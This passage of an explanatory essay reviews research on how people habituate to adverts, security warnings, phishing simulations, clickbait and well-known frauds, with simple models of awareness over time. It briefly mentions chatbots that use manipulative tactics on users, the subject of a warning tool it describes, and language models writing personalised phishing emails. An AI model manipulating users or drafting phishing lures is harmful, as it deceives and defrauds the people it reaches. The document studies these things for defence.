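Here α is the usual level of clicking, β is the effect of whatever influences everyone that day (such as Christmas shopping), τ is the immediate effect of the changed page, and δ is the effect of learning. Subtracting the untreated group's clicking from the long-treated group's gives τ + δ, while subtracting the newly treated group's gives δ alone.

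This design needs a very large pool of users and changes to the system that runs the experiments. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method for Microsoft that needs only the data from an ordinary experiment. They take the gap between the treated and untreated groups in a later period and subtract the gap in the first period, so (τ + δ) − τ again leaves δ. This works only if τ stays the same. If extra adverts draw more clicks in December than in November for seasonal reasons, the method counts the difference as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues think that large distortions like this are rare in practice. Google's researchers had found that even small ones could hide the learning effect, so Google's design gives stronger evidence where learning is slight.

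### What Google's users learned, and how fast

Hohnhold and colleagues followed users through ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each group, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves described the process reasonably well:

L(t) = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L(t) is the change in readiness after time t, L is the change once learning is complete, and k is the learning rate. One value of k fitted all ten groups. For example, if readiness to click eventually fell by 10 percent and the first half of that fall took three weeks (both figures are invented), readiness would have fallen by 5 percent after three weeks, 7.5 percent after six and 9.4 percent after twelve. The actual learning seems to have taken weeks to months, since people approached their new level during studies that usually lasted about three months.

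A common rate means that the speed of learning did not depend on how much there was to learn. It also suggests that people took about as long to regain interest in adverts as to lose it.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became less willing to click on adverts (blindness) or more willing (sightedness) depending on the quality of the adverts they had seen or clicked on before, meaning each advert's relevance and the quality of the page behind it. Habituation alone can't explain this, because repetition should only make people respond less. Search adverts vary with what people search for, so users had mostly not tired of one advert. They seem to have learned what to expect from search adverts in general, so each advertiser gained or lost from the quality of the others' adverts.

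Because the results are group averages, a 5 percent fall could mean that everyone clicked slightly less or that one user in twenty stopped clicking on adverts. Cookies are also an imperfect stand-in for people, because someone who deletes her cookies or uses several devices may see both versions of the page. This makes the groups more alike and the measured learning smaller. Hohnhold and colleagues think it unlikely that long-lived cookies produced the effect by accident, partly because advert quality predicted the results so well and larger changes produced larger effects.

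Google acted on the findings. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking. It then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. It introduced one step of this reduction over ten weeks, adding another tenth of its traffic each week, according to the original paper, which the writer Gwern quotes in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. Click rates rose at once in each group because the remaining adverts were better, then kept rising as people learned that adverts were worth looking at. Gwern estimates from the paper's graph that the total rise was at most 20 percent.

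Google's researchers estimated that the cuts in adverts would increase revenue in the long run. Gwern infers that people must also have searched far more, perhaps by 69 percent, since half as many adverts with 18 percent more clicks each would otherwise bring in only 59 percent of the clicks. This inference is weak because the 18 percent comes from a single cut while the halving comes from the whole series, and because advertisers may have paid more per click when there were fewer slots to buy.

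### Faster learning with more encounters

LinkedIn used almost the same design to study adverts in its mobile news feed. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between adverts, which is normally six items. For each spacing tested, about a million members saw adverts at that spacing for three months, while a much larger group saw it only 0.42 percent of the time and the normal spacing otherwise.

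Members who saw more adverts gradually clicked on a smaller share of them, and members who saw fewer gradually clicked on a larger share. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate ones, and most had not levelled off after three months.

Daily users changed their behaviour quickly and then stayed at the new level, while people who had not visited in the previous month changed slowly and eventually caught up. A natural explanation is that learning depends more on the number of encounters than on elapsed time. If so, people can adapt within weeks to something they see every day, but a pensioner who gets one fraudulent call a year has little chance to get used to them.

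Some people respond to more adverts by using a service less or leaving it. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* summarises a 21-month experiment on 34 million listeners of the American music-streaming service Pandora. By the end, each additional advert per hour had cut listening time by about 2 percent. About 41 percent of the loss came from people who had stopped using Pandora, and another 41 percent from people who listened on fewer days. The loss grew over time and seemed to level off only near the end, so a three-month study would have missed much of it. Google's researchers, by contrast, found no significant learned effect on the number of people who used its search engine, which they attributed to the quality of its adverts.

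### Decades of falling response

Advertisers often cite the long fall in click rates on banner adverts as proof that the public learns. In 1994 AT&T ran one of the first, on the HotWired website, and people in the industry often say that 44 percent of those who saw it clicked. Common estimates for later banners are around one click per thousand showings.

We can't treat a fall of that size as a measure of learning. Someone who is willing to click on one advert a day clicks on a tenth of them if she sees ten and a thousandth if she sees a thousand, without becoming any more resistant. The users changed too, since the web's first visitors were enthusiasts for whom a clickable picture was a novelty. Measurement also improved, and the recorded rate falls when companies stop counting clicks by automated programs, even if people's behaviour hasn't changed. Unlike the Google experiments, this comparison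 doesn't hold these factors constant.

Economists measure advertising's effect by its elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a company advertises 1 percent more. In *How Advertising Affects Sales* (1984), Assmus, Farley and Lehmann pooled earlier estimates and found an average short-term elasticity of about 0.22. In *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (2011), Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch pooled 751 estimates from studies published between 1960 and 2008 and found an average of 0.12. They also found that elasticities had declined over time.

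Learning may explain part of that decline, but more advertising per person would also weaken each advert, as rivals compete for the same attention. Better statistics could also have lowered the estimates. Companies often advertise more when they expect to sell more, so a crude analysis counts sales that would have happened anyway as effects of advertising, and later researchers had better ways to correct for this. Even if learning explained the whole drop, advertising would have kept about half its short-term effect on people who had lived with it all their lives.

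### New pictures and new formats

When response to an advert falls, advertisers change it. The marketer Neil Patel advises companies to replace an advert after three or four weeks, and claims that clicks fall faster between the fifth and seventh week. His firm sells marketing services and the figures are its own, so they are better evidence of what advertisers do than of how fast people tire of adverts. If a new picture for the same product does bring clicks back, people's resistance to the old picture did not transfer to the new one. Some of the recovery may come from people who disliked the first picture.

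Changing the format of adverts can overcome people's habit of ignoring them. In January 2020, Google restyled the adverts on its desktop search pages so that they looked more like ordinary results. Digiday's *Google's latest search results change further blurs what's an ad* reports a marketing agency's comparison of click rates for four of its clients in the week before the change and the week after. Desktop click rates rose for all four, by 4 to 10.5 percent. Mobile click rates fell slightly over the same two weeks, so a general rise in interest is an unlikely explanation. After an earlier restyling of the mobile pages, click rates had risen by 17 to 18 percent for two of three clients.

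Four clients over two weeks is thin evidence, and clicks may have fallen again once people got used to the new look. But the result fits the idea that people had learned to ignore adverts that looked a certain way. They may also have clicked without realising that these were adverts, in which case the new format worked partly by deceiving them.

Advertisers can respond cheaply to viewers who are tired of an ad or not paying attention to it by changing the picture or layout, without changing the offer or the way the ad persuades. Distrust should be harder to get around, because someone who has stopped believing a company's claims has reason to doubt them in any layout, as long as she recognises the company.

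### Warnings wear out too

People can stop paying attention to repeated warnings about manipulation, just as they do to repeated advertisements. Someone who has dismissed forty browser warnings without harm may dismiss the next one before reading it.

For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and further with later showings. It dropped much less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

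A smaller response in the visual areas does not prove that someone will ignore a warning, since the brain also needs less effort to process a familiar picture. The same group therefore also measured attention and behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In one experiment, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was considerably smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

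Changing how a warning looks reduces habituation, much as new pictures do for adverts, but it presumably does little for people who have learned that warnings are usually false alarms. Google's users paid more attention to adverts when earlier ones had been worth looking at. By the same reasoning, a security team that wants people to read its warnings should first cut the false alarms.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of a tool that warns users about manipulative chatbots. The participants saw repeated warnings as a potential burden and rarely used a panel that always listed every manipulative tactic. In the final version, one warning interrupts the conversation after the chatbot's third reply. After that, a small tag marks each manipulative reply, and users can open it for an explanation. The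 researchers did not compare this design with one that interrupts more often. Each person in their test had a single conversation and sent at most ten messages, which is too little use to show whether people would still read the tags after a month.

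## Phishing-awareness training: why the results are mixed

Employers who train their staff against phishing can send them fake emails during an ordinary working day and record who clicks. Unlike most studies of prebunking, these experiments test whether people use what they learned when nobody has asked them to look for a trick.

Employers mostly use two kinds of training. In an annual course, staff watch videos about online threats and take a quiz, often because a law or industry standard requires it. In embedded training, the employer periodically sends staff a simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicks its link, or in some companies enters a password on the fake website it leads to, sees a page explaining the trick and the signs they missed. The theory is that people learn best right after a mistake. The US health department recommends both kinds to medium and large healthcare organisations,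 according to Ho, Mirian and colleagues' *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), and embedded training has become a multi-billion-dollar industry.

### Why training looked effective

Researchers first tested embedded training in the laboratory. Volunteers played an office worker sorting an inbox, got a lesson when they fell for a phishing email, and then did better with later ones. But volunteers read the lessons, and in one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than most people spend on it at work.

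Companies' own figures have a different weakness. A company typically sends a simulated email every month and reports that fewer people click as the year goes on, but it has no untrained group to compare them with.

The best recent evidence of this kind comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European holding company through 2024. Employees received up to ten simulated phishing emails, and anyone who fell for one had to finish a short lesson before going back to work. In January, before the lessons began, 8.5 percent of the emails succeeded, compared with 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

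Nobody knows how far the rate would have fallen without the lessons. One email fooled 36 percent of its recipients, and two fooled nobody. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many staff were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. They credit the lessons, but chance alone could produce such a figure. The average employee received about ten emails, and 5.1 percent of all emails succeeded. If everyone had a fixed 5.1 percent chance of falling for each email and learned nothing all year, about 78 percent of those who fell at all would do so only once. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of another company. Half of the staff got no lessons, yet 69 percent of those who clicked once never clicked again.

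A better argument for training is that new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce at busy hiring times but accounted for about 25 percent of the successful attacks. They therefore fell for phishing at least three times as often as their colleagues, who had received more lessons but also knew better what a normal company email looks like.

### An experiment at a large hospital system

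Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950 people. In the untrained group, people who clicked a link saw only a "page not found" error. In the other four, they got a lesson, which was either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each type came in a generic version and a version about the email the person had just fallen for. The employer also split every group into four subgroups that received the phishing emails in different orders, so that no group would look better just because everyone in it got an easy-to-spot email in the same month.

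Trained staff had an average click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained staff, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance with so many people. But the choice of lure mattered much more than training. Across all groups, the click rates for the ten lures ranged from 1.8 percent for a request to reset an Outlook password to 30.8 percent for a change to the holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could report a drop of 29 points even if its staff had learned nothing.

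The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on six of the lures.

| Lure | Untrained group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to the holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

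Trained staff fell for the login lure about a third as often as untrained staff, but few people in either group fell for it. Nearly a third of recipients fell for the holiday lure, and no lesson made much difference against it. Lessons about the specific email someone had fallen for worked no better overall than generic ones.

In the first month 9.7 percent of staff clicked on a phishing email, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth, so avoiding a few is weak evidence that someone will resist the next one. This is a problem for embedded training, because it teaches only people who click, and only about 10 percent of staff clicked on a typical email. The 1.7-point difference also understates a lesson's effect on those who saw it, since the trained groups included many people who had not yet clicked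 on anything.

Even those who saw a lesson mostly ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. Some sessions may have lasted longer than recorded because people's browsers blocked the script that measured the time. People completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so they probably weren't ignoring the lessons just because they had grown tired of them.

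People who completed an interactive lesson were later 19 percent less likely to click on a phishing link than people who received one but didn't finish it. They may just have been more careful people already. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a static lesson did no better than those who left it unfinished. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because completing an interactive lesson may be a better sign of a careful person. It required answering every question, while completing a static lesson only required reaching a button at the bottom of the page.

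The experiment also made it possible to check whether the annual course helped, because staff had completed it at different times of year. If the course helped for a few months, staff who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who had taken it nearly a year earlier, but they didn't. This is evidence against a benefit that wears off, though it doesn't rule out a small permanent one, since there was no group that had never had to take the course.

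### When lessons did nothing, or did harm

The earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues (2021) had a worse result for training. Over 15 months, each of the 14,733 employees received eight simulated phishing emails. A random half were shown a page with an optional lesson whenever they fell for one. This half went on to enter passwords or take other dangerous actions 2,730 times, about 27 percent more than the 2,155 times in the other half.

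The lesson may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a security system that had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

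In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues then tested which part of embedded training is effective. They sent 4,554 employees of a Swiss company three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who fell for one got a lesson. Others got no lesson, only an email the next morning saying that they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again. The table covers people who entered login details at least once.

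| What people received after a failure | Fell for two of the three emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson and warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email was about as good as the lesson at stopping people from entering their details again, and better at stopping them from clicking. Lain and colleagues (2024) conclude that embedded training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds little. But the email also threatened compulsory training and went to the employee's manager, so fear of embarrassment may explain part of its effect.

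Interviews with 25 of the employees support the reminder explanation. Almost none had read the lesson, and the few who read it said they already knew what it taught. Many described rushing through a full inbox without thinking of phishing. They were like the Japanese fraud victims who had known about the fraud but did not think of it during the call.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested courses that staff took before receiving any simulated phishing email. At an American financial technology firm, 12,511 employees took either a video course with a quiz, the same course with interactive exercises, or no course until the experiment was over. Within three months, each received one simulated email. Of the trained staff, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained staff, a difference that could easily be chance.

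The title of their paper overstates the result. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, which left an untrained group of only 462 people. By a rough calculation, training could have lowered the click rate by as much as two points without the experiment detecting it. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 1.7-point gain in San Diego.

Rozema and Davis also rated their lures on a scale published by the US standards agency NIST, which counts a lure as hard if it contains few visible mistakes and suits the recipient's job. Click rates were 7.0 percent for easy lures, 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones. Training seemed to help more against hard lures than against easy ones, by about nine percentage points. This would be important if true, but it is uncertain because probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard lure.

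### Why the studies disagree, and how long the gains last

| Study | Untrained group | Typical gap between lesson and next test | Result for trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tóth and colleagues | None | About a month | Failures halved within a year |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 510 people | Two weeks or more | Fewer repeat failures |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3,950 people | About a month | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
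| Rozema and Davis | 462 people | Up to three months | No clear difference |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | About 7,370 people | About two months | 27 percent more dangerous actions |

The most favourable result comes from the one study without an untrained group. Among the other four, the gains were clearest when the next email arrived soon after the lesson. Lain and colleagues (2024) suggest this is because a reminder makes people alert for a few weeks, so a study with widely spaced emails will miss the effect. The table fits this explanation, although the four experiments also differed in their lessons, in their lures and in what they counted as a failure.

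Spacing can explain why training did no good in some studies, but not why it did harm in one. The false sense of security is still the best explanation for that harm.

Other research suggests that the benefit is short-lived. Several studies that Ho and colleagues review found that scores on security quizzes rose after a course but were back at their old level four to five months later. Another found that the improvement was gone after one month. If the benefit fades this quickly, an annual course would protect people for a few months of the year at best, and the San Diego data show no benefit even in the first 30 days. Frequent reminders might keep people alert for longer, but people might also start to ignore them, as they do repeated computer warnings.

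Tóth and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to their lessons being compulsory, unlike those in the first experiment by Lain and colleagues (2021). Making people read a lesson removes one obstacle, but they can still finish it without paying attention. The San Diego annual course and the courses at the financial firm were compulsory too. Lain and colleagues (2024) also found no benefit from a compulsory lesson for people who had failed twice, although only a few dozen people in each group had done so.

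### Wariness of a trick or of email in general

Tóth and colleagues describe a year of simulated attacks that gives a rough idea of what staff learned. Emails that used urgency or a show of authority succeeded no more often than others. Emails that appealed to helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better. Tóth and colleagues think that staff may have grown used to urgent demands, which would be a case of technique wear-out.

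However, success rates fell at a similar speed over the year for every kind of appeal. If staff had learned to see through particular techniques, some would probably have lost their effect faster than others. A uniform fall looks more like general caution, or something else that changed for everyone, such as phishing emails becoming easier to spot.

Like tests that contain only false headlines, most phishing experiments can't distinguish greater caution from better judgement, because they count failures only on fake emails. In the first experiment by Lain and colleagues (2021), staff also reported 7,191 real emails from outside the test as suspicious, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. But reporting a harmless email has little downside, so this is only weak evidence of excessive suspicion.

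### When one click is enough

A gain of 1.7 points could still be worthwhile, depending on what the attacker needs. If one stolen password is enough to get into a company's network, what matters is the chance that at least one recipient clicks. When each of n recipients clicks with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker emails 50 people and 10 percent of them would normally click, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. If training cuts the click rate to 8.3 percent, the chance is 1 − 0.917⁵⁰, or 98.7 percent. Training would have to cut the click rate to under 1.4 percent to bring the chance below half. In San Diego, trained staff clicked less often than that on only one of the ten lures, the login problem.

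Training looks better when the attacker writes to fewer people. With five recipients, the same improvement lowers the chance of at least one click from 41 to 35 percent. Training also looks better when every victim adds to the loss, as in telephone fraud against families. In the example with 50 recipients, the expected number of clicks falls from 5 to 4.15, and if each click led to a separate theft, the total loss would fall by the same 17 percent. The same training can therefore be nearly useless for protecting a company's network but still worthwhile for pensioners.

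The formula treats a click as a successful attack, which is too pessimistic. Some people click but leave when the fake site asks for a password. For those who stay, Ho and colleagues recommend technical protection, such as physical security keys and password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website. These would still help an employee who was fooled.

### Staff who report

Sending a phishing email to many people can also help the defenders, because one report may be enough to alert the security team, which can then block the fake site and remove the email from other inboxes. In the 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues (2021), staff could report emails with a button, and they reported about 9 percent of the simulated phishing emails. At that rate, an email sent to 50 people would be reported at least once about 99 percent of the time.

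Reports also came quickly, with about 10 percent arriving within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. A program sorted the reports first, leaving the security team only about one or two a day to check by hand. Over the last five months, the reports would have revealed 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent 28,830 emails to the company.

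A report of a phishing email can prevent the first click only if it arrives before that click. Rozema and Davis compared the timing of the first report and the first click for 17 lures that drew both. The report came first for nine of them, which typically gave the security team about half an hour to act. A later report can still help limit the damage, since the team can reset passwords and protect people who haven't opened the email yet.

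Training didn't clearly improve reporting at the financial firm, where trained staff reported 9.7 percent of the emails and untrained staff 8.9 percent, again too small a difference to rule out chance. Promising people a box of chocolates for a correct report had no effect in the second experiment by Lain and colleagues (2024). In the earlier experiment, people who heard back that they had correctly reported a phishing email went on to report more. This feedback takes little effort to give, so it is a sensible thing to try first.

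Reporting helps a group resist an attack that most of its members would not have noticed. But this depends on many people receiving the same or similar emails. If an attacker writes a different email to each person, one employee's report does little to help the security team find the other emails.

### Lures written by AI

Language models make it easy to write a different phishing email for each person, without the spelling mistakes that many people have learned to look for. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study of lateral phishing, in which the email comes from inside the victim's organisation. In that study, emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

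*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model had written using people's public social-media posts. Readers with moderate knowledge of phishing rated these emails as more realistic than another group rated ordinary phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77 on average), and found them less suspicious. Among the AI-written emails, the more personal ones also seemed less suspicious. The readers' knowledge of phishing evidently did not make the AI-written emails look dangerous to them.

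In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a second and more encouraging experiment, readers often distrusted what a professional-looking email asked them to do, such as confirm a password or check a document. An attacker can use a model to find out where people work and whom they know, but may not learn how their office normally handles such requests. This protection may not last once the attacker breaks into a colleague's account and can learn the office's routines from old emails.

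Neither of the two 2026 experiments compared trained with untrained people, so they can't show whether training works against AI-written lures. The older experiments give some reason for doubt. AI-written lures have few mistakes and a story that suits the recipient, like the lures rated hard on NIST's scale. The San Diego lessons had no measurable effect against the holiday-policy email, which was also plausible office mail. Training may have helped against hard lures at the financial firm, but the untrained comparison group was very small.

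The content of the training probably matters. Advice to look for bad spelling or a generic greeting is less useful when a language model writes the email. *Engineered Persuasion* recommends training people to verify requests and report suspicious emails, and to understand that personal details don't prove an email is genuine. An employee who always phones a colleague on a known number before sending a password would be safe however well the phishing email was written. She wouldn't need to recognise the email as fake, but she would have to follow the rule even when she was busy and the request looked normal.

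## How fast a population learns once a technique is known

A warning that protects everyone who hears it may still do little for a country, because many people never hear it and others forget it. How well a technique works a year after its public exposure depends on how many people are aware of it and how much that awareness helps each of them.

### A simple model

Suppose that each month a share a of the people who don't know about a technique learn of it, and a share d of the people who do know forget. If x is the share of the population that is aware, the monthly change in x is:

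a(1 − x) − dx

Soon after public exposure almost everyone is unaware, so far more people learn than forget. As awareness rises, fewer people are left to learn and more have something to forget. Awareness stops rising when the two flows are equal, at a level of:

a / (a + d)

Awareness approaches this level quickly at first and then more slowly, much as Google users' readiness to click on adverts changed. It gets about 63 percent of the way in one time constant, 1/(a + d), and halfway in about 0.69 of that time.

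If awareness removes a fraction q of the technique's effect on a person, the technique eventually keeps this share of its original effect on the population:

1 − q × a/(a + d)

The table uses a q of 0.48, a figure from research on how people resist AI persuaders. The values of a and d are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Learn per month (a) | Forget per month (d) | Awareness settles at | Time to get halfway | Effect that remains |
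|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 5% | 67% | 4.6 months | 68% |
| Twice as many learn | 20% | 5% | 80% | 2.8 months | 62% |
| Half as many forget | 10% | 2.5% | 80% | 5.5 months | 62% |
| The campaign has ended | 1% | 5% | 17% | 11.6 months | 92% |

Teaching twice as many people leads to the same level of awareness as halving the number who forget, but in half the time. In the last row, awareness falls from the level the campaign had reached, and half of the eventual drop happens in about a year.

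The value of q, the share of a technique's effect that knowing about it removes, limits what any awareness campaign can achieve. With a q of 0.48, the technique would keep 52 percent of its effect even if everyone knew about it and nobody forgot. *Exposed to Scams* suggests a higher q for fraud, since people in its survey who had already heard of a scam lost money 74 percent less often. If knowledge explained that whole difference, a scam everyone knew about would keep 26 percent of its effect.

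The model is too simple in two ways. It assumes that all aware people forget at the same rate, but in memory experiments people forget fast in the first days and slowly afterwards. It also gives every unaware person the same chance of learning, but people who follow the news may hear a warning within a week, while a pensioner who lives alone may be among the last. Awareness would then rise faster than the model predicts at first and more slowly later, and the people still unaware would include many of the people swindlers most want to reach.

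### Fraud after public exposure

Reported cases of the accident story in Japanese telephone fraud fell 86 percent in a year, much faster than this model allows. Knowing a particular story may protect people much better than a q of 0.48 implies, but swindlers also have reason to drop a story long before it stops working. If the accident story caught a third fewer people than before and a newer story had not weakened, a swindler would do best to switch completely. Cases of the accident story would then collapse, even though most of its potential victims could still fall for it. Case counts therefore reflect both what the public learned and which stories swindlers chose to use.

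Another fraud kept earning money for months after it was exposed. In 2018, spammers began sending emails that claimed to come from a hacker who had secretly filmed the recipient visiting a pornographic website. The supposed hacker threatened to send the video to everyone she knew unless she paid him in Bitcoin. The threat was false, but many of these "sextortion" emails quoted a password as proof. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, checked a sample of these passwords and found about half of them in data leaked from websites.

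Bitcoin payments are publicly recorded, so researchers can trace the income from such a scam. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues extracted the payment addresses from 4.3 million sextortion emails that a spam filter caught between October 2018 and February 2019. After excluding transfers between the spammers' own addresses and sums that did not match the demands, they counted 2,346 payments between June 2018 and April 2019, worth about $1.35 million. The true income was probably higher, because other emails may have used addresses missing from this sample.

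They call payments from September to March "almost steady". IBM and another security researcher had already described the scam publicly in 2018, and that exposure did not end it within a few months, though few potential victims would have read a security blog. The income was less even than "steady" suggests. October, November and January brought in $336,979, $286,462 and $250,189, about two-thirds of the eleven-month total. December was lower than January, so income did not decline smoothly after a first wave.

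Researchers also can't tell from income alone whether people were becoming harder to frighten, because income depends on how many emails the spammers sent, how much they asked for and how many recipients believed them. The largest batch in the data, 1.8 million emails in Czech, went out in December, which was not one of the best months for income. Czech recipients may have been wary by then, but the emails also asked for less than 300 euros, while English ones asked for $745 on average, so the same number of payers would have brought in far less. To measure learning, researchers would need the share of recipients who paid each month. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues could not calculate it because every email in their data had been stopped before it reached anyone.

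The spammers kept varying the story across the 4.3 million emails, which belonged to 35 campaigns. In one campaign the sender claimed to belong to an international hacking group, in another he claimed to have a virus that no security program could detect, and in a third he said he was sending a last warning. The threat was always the same, so these were new stories for the same technique. The spammers also reused payment addresses across campaigns, so they could not tell which story earned the most. A persuader that tracked its results could drop a failing story much sooner.

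Awareness would have to be very effective to make such a fraud unprofitable. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues estimate that renting a network of hijacked computers to send the emails would have cost about $110,000 over the eleven months, or 8 percent of the income. If awareness had cut the income to 68 percent, as in the first row of the table, the spammers would still have taken about $920,000, more than eight times that cost. The estimate excludes the costs of writing the emails and turning Bitcoin into cash, but these would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Email fraud can continue even with tiny success rates. An earlier study of spam for medicines, which Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite, counted 28 sales from 350 million emails.

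### Headlines that hold something back

Clickbait headlines seem like a good case for measuring wear-out. They work by withholding the fact the reader wants, as in "She opened her late father's toolbox. Nobody expected this." The American website Upworthy made the style famous on Facebook, and nearly everyone who uses social media has seen it hundreds of times.

Upworthy also left unusually good data. Its editors wrote several combinations of headline and picture for each article and showed each visitor one at random. *TEA-Time* (2026), a paper on how experimental results carry over to later dates, uses an archive of 32,487 of these tests from January 2013 to April 2015. In principle, a researcher could track, month by month, how much better a teasing headline did than a plain one for the same article. Changes in the subjects or the size of the audience would matter little, because each test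 compares headlines on the same article at the same time.

From late June 2013 to early January 2014, a technical fault made the website's servers show visitors one headline at a time instead of picking one at random for each visitor. Visitors at different hours therefore saw different headlines, so any difference in clicks could reflect the hour rather than the headline. The archive's maintainers estimate that this affected about 22 percent of all tests. *TEA-Time* uses only tests from 11 January 2014 onwards, which leaves less than 16 months of data and misses the period when the style was newest.

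How often publishers use clickbait is easier to measure than how well it attracts readers, but it is a poor guide to what readers have learned. *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022) cites a study that noted a slow decline in clickbait over the previous decade, and reports that Facebook twice changed how it ranks posts to curb clickbait. Publishers may therefore have used less of it because Facebook showed it to fewer people, even if readers were just as tempted to click.

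Other evidence points the opposite way. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes a study of headlines from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and ABC News Australia, along with some 30 million from other outlets. Over time, the headlines became more like Upworthy's on most of the features measured. Editors probably would not have moved towards this style if it had stopped attracting readers, although they may have copied competitors without checking.

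A study of news outlets' tweets, reported by UC Davis, fits the idea that the most familiar tricks lose their effect first. Tweets with clickbait features got more likes and retweets overall, but exaggerated wording, numbered lists and hints at what the article would reveal lowered engagement. These are probably the forms that readers know best. The study compared tweets with one another and did not follow the same trick over time, so these forms may always have been weaker. It also didn't measure clicks, and people may well click on a teasing headline that they would be embarrassed to share.

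### Why famous frauds survive

In an advance-fee fraud, a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for a small payment to release it. The best-known version is an email about millions of dollars stuck in Nigeria. By 2011 the fraud was so notorious that "Nigerian scam" was one of five completions Google offered for "Nigeria". Yet 51 percent of the emails in an online catalogue of such scams named Nigeria, and 34 percent named some other West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers who lie about everything else don't lie about where they are from.

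"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an implausible email saves the swindler time. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that may take weeks, and that time is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. A believable email would attract many such people. An email about Nigerian millions puts off nearly everyone who has heard of the scam, and the few who reply are the ones most likely to pay. Publicity about the scam therefore helps the swindler choose his victims.

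Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked this out with the same ROC curve that psychologists use to study how people judge headlines. The swindler has to tell people who would pay (the "viable" ones) from those who would not. Let v be the share of the population that is viable, G the gain from a viable person, and C the cost of working on someone who never pays. Working on everybody is profitable only if v is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in 100 is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

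Otherwise he has to be selective. If he pursues a share tp of the viable people and a share fp of the others, his average return per member of the population is:

v × tp × G − (1 − v) × fp × C

Being less selective raises both tp and fp. He does best at the point where the next few people he adds would cost as much as they bring in, which is where the slope of the ROC curve equals:

(1 − v)/v × C/G

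As viable people become rarer, this slope gets steeper. A steeper slope on a ROC curve means a smaller tp, so the swindler should pursue a smaller share of the viable people who are left. The table follows one of Herley's examples, in which a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. Given one viable person and one who isn't, this swindler would pick the viable one 90 percent of the time.

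| Viable share of the population | Share of viable people he pursues | Share of the population he defrauds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 34.0% | 0.34% |
| 0.5% | 21.3% | 0.11% |

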